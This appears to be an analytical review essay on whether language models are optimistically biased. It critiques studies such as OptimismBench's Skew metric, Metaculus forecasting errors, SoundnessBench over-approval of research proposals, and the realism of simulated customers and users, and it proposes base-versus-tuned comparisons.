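|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy stories, accurate forecasts | 40 | 55 | 65 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Typical stories, rosy forecasts | 40 | 55 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Happy stories, rosy forecasts | 40 | 55 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Forecasts match stories, new café | 40 | 55 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
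| Forecasts match stories, café in trouble | 80 | 55 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 40 |

The first two rows show that each bias can occur without the other. In the first, the model's fictional cafés nearly always survive, but its forecast for the owner is accurate. In the second, the stories would seem normal to a reader, but the forecast puts the owner's risk at half its true level.

In the last two rows, the model forecasts the same 40% failure rate that appears in its stories. This happens to be exactly right for new cafés but is 40 percentage points too low for cafés in trouble. So even when a model's forecasts fully match its stories, we can't tell from the match alone how large the forecasting error will be.

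The row in which stories and forecasts are both rosy is ambiguous evidence for carry-over, even though it looks like the best evidence. The stories might be happy because raters liked happy endings, while the forecasts might be rosy because the base model's forecasts already were.

### What a decisive test needs

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to give the same situations to a base model and its tuned version, ask each for both stories and forecasts, and know what really happened. For a model $m$ and a request $q$, the average tilt over $N$ situations is

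$$b(m,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(m,q)-o_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the good outcome and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For stories, $p_i$ is the share that end well among, say, 100 written from the same situation. The effect of post-training is the difference between the two models:

$$b(\text{tuned},q)-b(\text{base},q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(\text{tuned},q)-p_i(\text{base},q)\big)$$

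Comparing a chat-tuned model's forecasts with its base model's on the same questions shows whether post-training made them more optimistic. The real outcomes are the same for both models, so they cancel out of this comparison, but they are needed to tell whether either model's forecasts are too optimistic. If post-training shifts the stories toward good outcomes but doesn't change the forecasts, the tilt it added to the stories hasn't carried over.

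Researchers should decide which outcome counts as good before seeing any answers. They should also word half the questions so that "yes" is the bad outcome, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "yes" would look optimistic. Both models should get the same prompt format in at least one version of the test. When Shapira and colleagues did this, the base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost.

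Lu's experiment comes closest to testing this. It asks for both stories and direct forecasts, supplies the same news for each, and uses questions with known outcomes, but it has no base models and doesn't sort outcomes into good and bad. Its sample would be large enough. o3's direct forecasts have a Brier score of 0.135, so their errors have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.135}\approx0.37$, and 334 independent questions would give the average tilt to within about 4 percentage points. But many Metaculus questions have no clearly good answer, and with only 100 usable ones the margin would be about 7 points.

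A further experiment could test whether the same tendency affects both stories and forecasts. Researchers could train one copy of a tuned model on love stories that end badly and another on love stories that end well, then ask both to forecast how real cafés will do. Neither copy would learn anything about business from the stories, so if the first gave gloomier forecasts, its storytelling habits would be the likely reason.

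## Do models give good outcomes too high a probability?

To show that a model's forecasts are optimistic, a study needs a record of what happened and a definition of a good outcome. Studies of models have tended to lack one or the other.

If nobody has decided which outcomes are good, optimism is easy to confuse with a lean toward "yes". Suppose that 60% of cafés in some town survive their first year, and a model puts the chance of survival at 70%. The model could be optimistic, or it could tend to give high numbers to whatever the question mentions. Asking separately for the chance that a café closes in its first year would tell the two apart. The true figure is 40%, so an optimistic model would answer 30% and a model that leans toward "yes" would answer 50%.

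In symbols, let $q$ be the true chance of success in percent, $d$ the model's optimism and $a$ its lean toward "yes". Its answers about success and failure are then

$$s^+=q+d+a,\qquad s^-=(100-q)-d+a$$

A question about success alone gives only the sum of $d$ and $a$.

Overconfidence is a separate problem from optimism, because a model can also be far too sure of a bad outcome, such as the café closing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that five models overestimated the chance that their own answers were right by 20% to 60%.

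### Asking about success and failure separately

For the benchmark OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In another, a clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. For each scenario, a model gives the probability of success from 0 to 100 in one request and the probability of failure in another. Most models answered each question ten times.

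The two answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama score the difference, which they call Skew, and average it over the scenarios:

$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

A positive Skew counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Across six languages, scores varied far more between models than between languages for the same model, so Skew seems to capture a real tendency.

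### What Skew measures

But that habit isn't optimism. Without the brackets, the formula is

$$\text{Skew}=s^++s^--100$$

and swapping the answers for success and failure doesn't change it. Here are some possible answers to a question where the true chance of success is 50%:

| Success | Failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 |
| 60 | 55 | +15 |
| 55 | 60 | +15 |

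Extremely optimistic and extremely pessimistic models both score zero. The paper's abstract uses the answers 70 and 15 to illustrate the kind of distortion the benchmark can detect. These answers look optimistic, but the formula classifies them as pessimistic.

Putting the earlier expressions for $s^+$ and $s^-$ into the formula gives $\text{Skew}=2a$. The optimism term $d$ cancels, leaving twice the lean toward "yes".

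This criticism holds only if the failure answers give the chance that the bad outcome happens, and the examples in the appendix show that they do. One negative question, for instance, asks for the chance that a person is no longer exercising regularly. For the student with the exam, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, and explained that failure was less likely. Cho and Koshiyama score this pair at −8 and call it a pessimistic response, although GPT-5.4 gave passing over three times the probability of failing.

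The data give no more reason to think the success answer is inflated than to think the failure answer is, so we can't justify the label by assuming that only the success answer is inflated.

#### The separate averages

The appendix also gives average answers for success and failure for six of the models, from a smaller pilot run. These do contain information about direction:

| | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
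|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five models with an optimistic Skew rated failure as more likely than success. Sonnet, which is pessimistic by that measure, also rated failure as more likely, but by a smaller margin than Haiku or Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

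Cho and Koshiyama notice part of the problem when they point out that GPT-5.4 mini overrates both outcomes and isn't optimistic in the usual sense. They define optimism in that sense as a success average above 50 and a failure average below 50, and none of the six models meets that definition. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro meet their definition of pessimism, though Haiku only barely does.

Half of the last column equals $q-50+d$. Every model saw the same scenarios, so $q$ is the same for all of them, and differences in this number are differences in optimism. The most and least optimistic of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are both from Google and differ by only about five points.

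The scenarios are invented and have no true success rate, so we can't tell whether any of the six models is too optimistic. Their estimates would all be too high if 40% of such students, shopkeepers and exercisers succeed in real life, and all too low if 60% do.

#### A lean toward "yes" isn't universal

Survey researchers call the human version of this habit acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for it with thousands of reworded questions about legal texts and found that they leaned toward "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". The OptimismBench scores are consistent with models leaning in different directions, since most models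 scored above zero and two of Anthropic's scored below it.

### Before and after tuning

The most important claim in OptimismBench is that post-training sets the direction of the bias. Cho and Koshiyama concluded this after running the same test on eleven base models and their chat-tuned versions. Base models often fail to produce the requested format, so the last column shows how many of the base model's answers a program could read.

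| | Base Skew | Tuned Skew | Readable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
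| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | at least 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

Skew fell with tuning in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. That pattern is too regular to dismiss, and it suggests that different developers' post-training has opposite effects on the sum of the two answers. But a change in the sum doesn't show whether a model became more optimistic. Tuning raised the sum by about 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which could mean more optimism, if only its estimates of success rose, or more pessimism, if only its estimates of failure did.

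The score could change even if the model didn't judge the scenarios at all. A model that answered 68 to every question would have a Skew of +36, the same as tuned Gemma.

The comparison is more informative as a measure of consistency. A perfectly consistent model scores zero, and tuning moved five of the eleven pairs closer to zero and six further away. So post-training doesn't reliably make a model's probabilities for opposite outcomes, such as passing and failing an exam, add up to 100%.

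Even this is doubtful for the Mistral pair, since nearly nine in ten of the base model's answers were unreadable. For the two larger Llama base models, around 40% were unreadable. Cho and Koshiyama say these failures were unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure, but the readable answers could still differ from the unreadable ones in other ways.

A directional comparison would need separate averages for success and failure for each base model and its tuned version, but the appendix gives them only for the six tuned models above. The comparison would work even with invented scenarios, because the unknown $q$ would cancel out. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the models' responses, so anyone could do the calculation.

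#### Known rates, risks and recommendations

OptimismBench also tested 15 further scenarios in which the question states the base rate, and found no tilt. In one, a graduate program accepts 25% of applicants, and every model repeated that figure. This shows that the models can report a known probability, but doing so takes little judgment.

Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other kinds of rating in a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. All seven models scored between +16 and +42 when they rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, but six scored between −13 and −70 when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as a switch from optimism to caution.

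The same objection applies to both results. An opportunity and a risk can both be highly significant, so those ratings need not add up to 100. Llama 3.3 70B scored about −70 on recommendations, so its two ratings added up to only about 30. It could have rated acting at 30 and not acting at 0, which would not be cautious. The reversal shows that models tend to give high ratings for significance and low ratings for recommendations.

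The importance of an outcome has little to do with its probability. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found that most models rated gains as feeling more intense than equal losses, but this doesn't imply that they thought gains were more likely.

### Forecasts of real events

Questions about real events supply the true outcomes that OptimismBench lacks, so researchers can calculate a signed error, the forecast probability minus the outcome.

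*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions. The average forecast was 57% and the median 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events happened, or about 45%, so the forecasts were about 12 points too high on average. This result could easily be partly luck, because the forecasts all concern the same 31 events, and the error would have nearly disappeared if four more of them had happened.

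A larger study found errors of similar size. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, each with a short background description, and asked for a single number with no explanation. All three overestimated how often the events would happen:

| | Average signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.8 points | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +7.1 points | 0.161 |
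| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +14.0 points | 0.182 |

If the questions are independent, the margin of error on each average is about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Metaculus community's forecasts were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084, less than half the models' average.

The models made these forecasts in 2025 about events from 2019 to 2025, so their training data probably contained some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were nearly certain and correct. Those questions add almost nothing to the signed error, so leaving them out would raise the average signed error to roughly 16 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude and 19 for Gemini. Those figures are probably too high, since the rule also removes questions that were simply easy.

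#### "Yes" isn't always good news

Spiro measured a lean toward "yes", which isn't necessarily optimism. A typical Metaculus question asks whether something will happen before a given date, and "yes" could mean a new vaccine or a new war.

The errors by topic are slight evidence of optimism. On average, the three models overestimated probabilities by 25 points for technology, 17 for society, 12 for health, 8 for economics and 7 for geopolitics. Technology questions are presumably often about welcome advances and geopolitics questions about conflict, so some optimism on top of a lean toward "yes" would produce this order. But the technology figure is based on 24 questions, and before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters also overestimated the probability of technology events by 25 points and geopolitical ones by about 7.

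Spiro takes this resemblance as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data. They may have, but there's a simpler possibility. If unusually few of the technology events in the sample happened, human and model forecasts of them would both have a large positive error.

Shared outcomes also complicate the study's main finding, that the models' errors correlate at about 0.77. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief about the world. The models may well make the same mistakes, but the correlation by itself overstates how similar their reasoning is.

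Models could lean toward "yes" without any bias toward expecting events to happen. People tend to write questions about things that might happen but usually don't, so a model that knows little about an event and answers near 50% will give too high a probability on average. When GPT-4o and the other models gave a probability of about 50%, the events happened less than half the time.

Sorting the questions into those about good events and those about bad events would separate this from optimism. In the notation used earlier, the average signed error is $a+d$ for the first group and $a-d$ for the second, so the optimism, $d$, is half the difference between the two averages. Spiro's forecasts would be enough for a first attempt.

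### How optimistic people are

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. They use the term optimism bias for the tendency to overestimate how likely good outcomes are and underestimate how likely bad ones are. A well-known example is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take because they base their forecasts on their plans and ignore how similar plans turned out.

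*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the market price serves as a probability. In these markets, users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The markets resolved "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. The gap was 0.9 points for markets that other users made about events outside anyone's own life.

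Chen and colleagues also looked at markets about outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, and found no overpricing. This supports optimism as the explanation for the difference above, rather than a general lean toward "yes" that is larger for personal questions, although they treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

The optimism came mostly from the other traders. Most markets opened at the default price of 50%. Within a day, traders pushed prices for outside events down toward the rate at which such events happen, but they barely moved the prices for people's goals. Later, the people whose goals were being bet on helped correct those prices. Their own trades supplied 38% of the movement toward the true outcome, compared with 9% in markets on outside events.

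This is surprising because in laboratory studies, observers usually predict a person's behavior less optimistically than the person does. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stranger on Manifold sees the goal but knows little about the person's habits or progress. Similarly, a model advising the café owner reads her plan but doesn't learn about the two earlier businesses she gave up on unless she mentions them. It could be optimistic for the same reason as the traders, rather than because of post-training.

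The human gap of 4.4 points on Manifold isn't comparable to the models' errors of 7 to 14 points on Metaculus questions. The human figure comes from a market in which many people correct each other, while the models' figures come from single answers, given without reasoning, to questions about other things. A fair comparison would have models estimate the probability of meeting each of the same 6,150 goals from the information available on the first day.

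### Approving weak research plans

*SoundnessBench* tests judgment of plans more directly. It uses research proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results.

One unsound proposal is to use the absolute value as a neural network's activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input), in the hope of making the network's internal representations more "individualized". The only planned test is on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits.

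The conference's reviewers judged 641 of the 1,099 proposals sound and 458 unsound. With an ordinary prompt, twelve models wrongly approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. This isn't quite enough to show optimism, because a model with poor judgment could wrongly reject as many sound ones. Comparing the share of all proposals each model approved with the 58% that were sound gives a signed error, which shows whether the model approved too many or too few. The table lists this error for the seven models that OptimismBench also tested, with approval shares calculated from the published error rates.

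| | OptimismBench Skew | Share approved | Over-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 | 99% | +40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +13.1 | 65% | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 58% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.1 | 91% | +32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 | 87% | +29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 87% | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 81% | +23 |

Most models, including the two that OptimismBench labels pessimistic, approved far too many proposals. GPT-5.4, which OptimismBench labels optimistic, approved almost exactly the right number, though often the wrong ones. Skew was therefore a poor guide to which models would be cautious on this task.

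The reviewers labeled the proposals after reading the full papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of a plan. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The published scores imply that the researchers considered about 26% of these proposals sound, compared with 36% for the reviewers. The models approved about 72% on average, and even GPT-5.4 approved 38%. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so their lower approval rate may partly reflect individual standards.

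GPT-5.4 had difficulty with subtler flaws, but it could detect severe ones. When the benchmark's developers introduced severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

#### The base model approved just as many

The direction of the error is clear on this task, so comparing a base model with its tuned version is more informative here than in OptimismBench. With the ordinary prompt, the base and tuned versions of one Qwen3.5 model each caught about 19% of the unsound proposals and approved about 88% of all proposals, which was 30 percentage points too many. The cause of this model's leniency was therefore already present before post-training.

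If anything, tuning made the model steadier. Under the aggressive prompt, which tells a model to reject proposals unless the evidence is clear, the base version approved about 3% of them and the tuned version about 14%.

This is evidence against the idea that post-training makes models too favorable toward plans, but it covers only one model and one task. A recent base model may have seen plenty of assistant-style text in pretraining, which would make it more like its tuned version. The benchmark also leaves out proposals with middling scores, so a model could agree with the reviewers about how good each plan is and still use a different threshold for calling a plan sound.

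### Good news and bad news

A model's estimates can also become optimistic if it gives more weight to good news than to bad. Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to their scenarios and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for new estimates. An encouraging sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, while a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10.

The sentences giving the good and bad news may not have been equally strong, however. For a startup, the good news was that several customers had stayed for multiple contracts, and the bad news was that expenses were growing almost as quickly as revenue, which would be a good result for many startups. The experiment shows that a single sentence can change an estimate a lot, so the owner's description of her café will affect the answer she gets.

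Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested this under tighter control with Claude v1.3, a model from 2023. In each of four imaginary casinos, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with fixed chances of paying out, and saw the result of each choice. Schubert and colleagues then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to its choices. After each result $r$, the estimated value $V$ of the machine changes by

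$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha\,(r-V_t)$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ can differ for results that are better and worse than expected. The fitted rates were 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a machine valued at 0.50 would rise to about 0.94 after a win but fall only to 0.45 after a loss.

Over many plays, the average estimate for a machine that pays out with probability $p$ settles at

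$$\bar V=\frac{0.87\,p}{0.87\,p+0.10\,(1-p)}$$

This is 0.74 for a machine that pays out a quarter of the time and 0.96 for one that pays out three quarters of the time. A learner like this would still prefer the better machine but would greatly overrate both.

Schubert and colleagues inferred these values from Claude's choices, though, and a habit of repeating the last choice would also look like a weak reaction to losses. People showed the same asymmetry, but less strongly, in an earlier experiment with the same design.

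Two variations show that Claude favored evidence that it had chosen well, not good results in general. When it also saw what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. When the prompt described someone else making the choice, the asymmetry disappeared. A model that is told how the owner's café is doing is in much the same position, so this experiment gives no reason to expect it to discount her bad months. There would be more reason to worry if the model were setting the prices and reading the sales figures itself.

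## Do simulated people react too favourably?

Advice often works only if somebody else cooperates. If a model tells the café owner to ask her landlord for a lower rent, the result depends on his answer, and a model that writes out what happens next has to make up that answer. Researchers have compared simulated replies with what real people wrote or did at the same point. These comparisons are a closer test than fiction of whether the happy-ending tilt carries over to predictions, because the right answer comes from a person's behavior rather than an author's taste.

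A simulated landlord can be too polite without being too generous. He might refuse to lower the rent by saying, "Thank you so much for raising this, but I'm afraid the rent has to stay where it is." If a real landlord would also refuse, only more bluntly, the model has still predicted the rent correctly. Most studies of simulated people measure some mixture of manners and decisions, and the evidence on manners is much stronger than the evidence on decisions.

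### Customers with a real choice

Many such studies compare simulated people with people who are paid to play a part. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead uses conversations with customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. The conversations come from a Chinese matchmaking service that uses a language model to sell its services to parents seeking a spouse for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

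Chen sampled 374 of them, 181 with parents who never paid and 193 with parents who did, and paused each one after 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. At each pause, Claude received the real conversation so far and a short profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A labeling model then rated the real next message and the simulated one for engagement on the same scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

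At one stop, the real parent wrote "Busy", which the labeling model classed as resisting. The simulated parent asked "How much?", which it classed as considering. The bias at that stop is the simulated score minus the real one:

$$D=\delta(\text{simulated})-\delta(\text{real})=3-0=3$$

At another stop, the real parent wrote "No need" (0) and the simulated one wrote "Tell me about it" (2), a bias of 2. Chen chose these examples to show the problem, and the average bias is much smaller, at +0.40 for parents who never bought and +0.09 for parents who did. The table gives the percentage of messages at two of the stages.

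| | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Considering | 21.9 | 40.1 | 33.7 | 46.6 |

Claude mostly replaced refusals and vague replies with interest in the price. It didn't invent purchases, as 4.3% of non-buyers' messages were at the "deciding" stage in both the real and the simulated conversations.

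### The simulator can't know who will buy

Chen concludes that the model reproduces buyers almost exactly, but not people who will leave without buying. The main evidence is the gap of 0.30 between the two groups' biases, though even a perfect simulator would show a gap like this.

Suppose that 100 parents have had the same conversation so far. Fifty now write "Busy" and never buy, while the other fifty ask the price and later pay. A perfect simulator writes each reply half the time, so its average score is 1.5. It looks 1.5 points too keen compared with the non-buyers, who score 0, and 1.5 points too reluctant compared with the buyers, who score 3. The gap between the groups is 3 points, although the simulator has made no mistake. A parent's real message contains information about the later decision that the simulator can't get from the conversation so far.

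The average over all customers is a fairer test, since a perfect simulator should score about zero on it. About half of the customers in Chen's sample bought, compared with 28% of all the service's customers, so the last column weights buyers and non-buyers to match their shares of the full set of conversations.

| | Non-buyers | Buyers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
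| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

By default, both models made simulated customers too keen by about a third of a stage. This favorable bias affected both buyers and non-buyers, and at the first stop it was nearly the same for each group, at +0.25 for non-buyers and +0.20 for buyers. The buyers' average bias was small because they were too keen at the first two stops and not keen enough at the last, so the errors partly cancelled.

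In the third row, the prompt explained that real parents may be bored, stall or not answer, and told the model not to feign interest out of politeness. This instruction seems to have removed most of the bias, since the average is near zero, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Chen argues instead that it only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, because the gap between the groups barely changed, and that better prompting can't fix the problem. But even a perfect simulator would produce this pattern of a slightly positive bias for non-buyers, a slightly negative one for buyers and an average near zero. Claude may still have misjudged individual parents in ways that average out.

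#### Interest or good manners?

The labeling model may mistake politeness for interest. One real parent ended with "Thanks teacher", which Chen describes as a polite way to close the conversation, but the model labeled it as considering a purchase. If the model tends to do this, and if Claude writes more politely than the real parents do, then some of the measured interest is just politeness. Labels from a second model, made by DeepSeek, showed even larger biases, but both models could make the same mistake, and people haven't checked the labels.

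The paper's title also overstates what its method can show. The study makes comparisons only at points where a real parent wrote a message, so it measures how keen parents sound while they are still talking and doesn't capture when they stop replying.

After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated parents were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real parents. After a neutral question, the two groups differed by only about one percentage point. A bias that varies with what the adviser does is a bigger problem than a constant one, because it could change which advice looks best.

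All of this evidence comes from one author and one Chinese service, where parents negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly. Chen attributes the bias to instruction tuning, arguing that it rewards models for being helpful and engaged and gives them few examples of people losing interest. That's plausible but untested, since both simulators were tuned models. A base model and its tuned version could write messages for the same stops, and comparing their average scores would show how much of the bias tuning added, without needing the payment records.

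### Manners, facts and success

Simulated customers are polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the same customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop returns. Both groups dealt with the same agent. GPT-4o used words such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the human ones.

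The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The customers had little opportunity to agree too easily, because each had an assigned goal, such as returning an air purifier, and couldn't decide to keep it after all. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's success mostly to how simulated customers share information and put up with mistakes. When the agent asked for his details, the person returning the purifier typed his name and ZIP code, got an authentication error, and had to try again. The task took him eight turns, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, gave the same details in complete sentences and finished in three.

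A simulated user with a more human style doesn't necessarily produce more realistic results. In the main comparison, GPT-4o had one of the least human styles, scoring 31.5 out of 100, while Qwen3-235B had the highest score, 60.8. But the agent's success rates with GPT-4o were closer to its success rates with people. They differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points across groups of easier and harder tasks, compared with 11.7 for Qwen3-235B. Success rates with different groups of people differed from one another by about 8 points.

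Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini's manners more realistic by telling it, for 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. The sample is small, but a developer who checked only the tone would have wrongly concluded that the simulator had improved.

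Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate people's conversations with the agent. It rated the experience more favourably than the people themselves did, scoring the agent as much more human-like and giving higher ratings for willingness to use it again. But it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

#### The hardest tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same benchmark, seems to show that simulated customers make an agent look worse. It first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. It then gave 18 of the tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, to human customers with the same agent. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. But on those where it had succeeded 60%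 of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The result for the hardest tasks partly follows from how they were selected. If the simulated success rate is zero, the human rate can only be equal or higher. Some of those tasks may have failed five times by bad luck, in which case a sixth run with GPT-4o might have succeeded too. To avoid mistaking this selection effect for pessimism, one would need to rerun the chosen tasks with simulated customers and use only the new results.

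The overall average is less sensitive to this problem. By design, the simulated success rate over the six levels is 50%, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%, so the simulation was about five points too favourable. But Seshadri and colleagues also split the participants by dialect, and the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore about right on average for the first group and 11 points too favourable for the second. Some of the apparent optimism may arise because the model writes like the customers the agent understands best.

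#### Pleasant words and extra clicks

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure tone and action separately. They used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform that also sells goods. Given a user's history and current situation, a model had to predict what that user did next.

In customer service chats, real users often expressed strong negative feelings, while models simulating them wrote mostly neutral or positive messages. Chen, Xu and colleagues call this a "utopian" bias. It concerns only how people talk, since a customer could demand a refund just as firmly in pleasant language.

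The other error, which they call "hyper-activity", is overestimating how often people act. In the real records, users took a given action, such as liking a video or buying a product, in fewer than 10% of cases. The models overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Optimism could explain this, but so could a lean toward "yes", like the one OptimismBench measured. The 22 recorded actions also include disliking a video, unfollowing its maker and reporting a live stream, and a model with that lean would predict too many of these as well. Separate error rates for welcome and unwelcome actions would show whether the cause is optimism or a lean toward "yes".

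The simulated users were also too much like one another. Telling the model more about each individual is part of the remedy. Qwen3-235B scored 0.26 on F1 when given a user's own history, compared with 0.12 when given no history or somebody else's. F1 penalizes both missed and invented actions and has a maximum of 1. This suggests that the café owner should describe how her landlord responded to earlier requests, because otherwise the model will probably write an average landlord.

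### Simulated users who argue

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most simulated users object more than real people do, which suggests that tuned models don't simply make everybody agreeable. The study uses records of people talking to chatbots and looks at moments when the assistant either challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Several models wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each message pushed back, for instance by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had written. The table gives the percentage of messages that pushed back.

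| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

The real-user row covers the full sample of 1,777 conversations. The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of these, and real users pushed back in that subset at nearly the same rates as in the full sample.

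Luna, the main simulator, was just as likely to object when the assistant agreed with the user as when it didn't. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user kept defending the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

Luna's objections depended largely on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time after the assistant endorsed a position that another model judged correct, and 58.1% of the time after it endorsed one judged incorrect. The rates for real users were much closer, at 7.2% and 12.2%. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced its tendency to object more to incorrect positions, but didn't remove it.

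Simulated people who reason too well could react more or less favourably than real people would. A simulated landlord might accept a sound argument for lower rent that the real one would ignore, or reject a weak argument that would have persuaded the real one. Huang didn't test negotiations, so this is speculation, but it could make predictions wrong for reasons unrelated to kindness.

Luna was both more argumentative and more appreciative than the people it was imitating. It acknowledged what the assistant had written in 15.9% of messages after a challenge and 26.0% after an endorsement, compared with 2.1% and 5.5% for real users.

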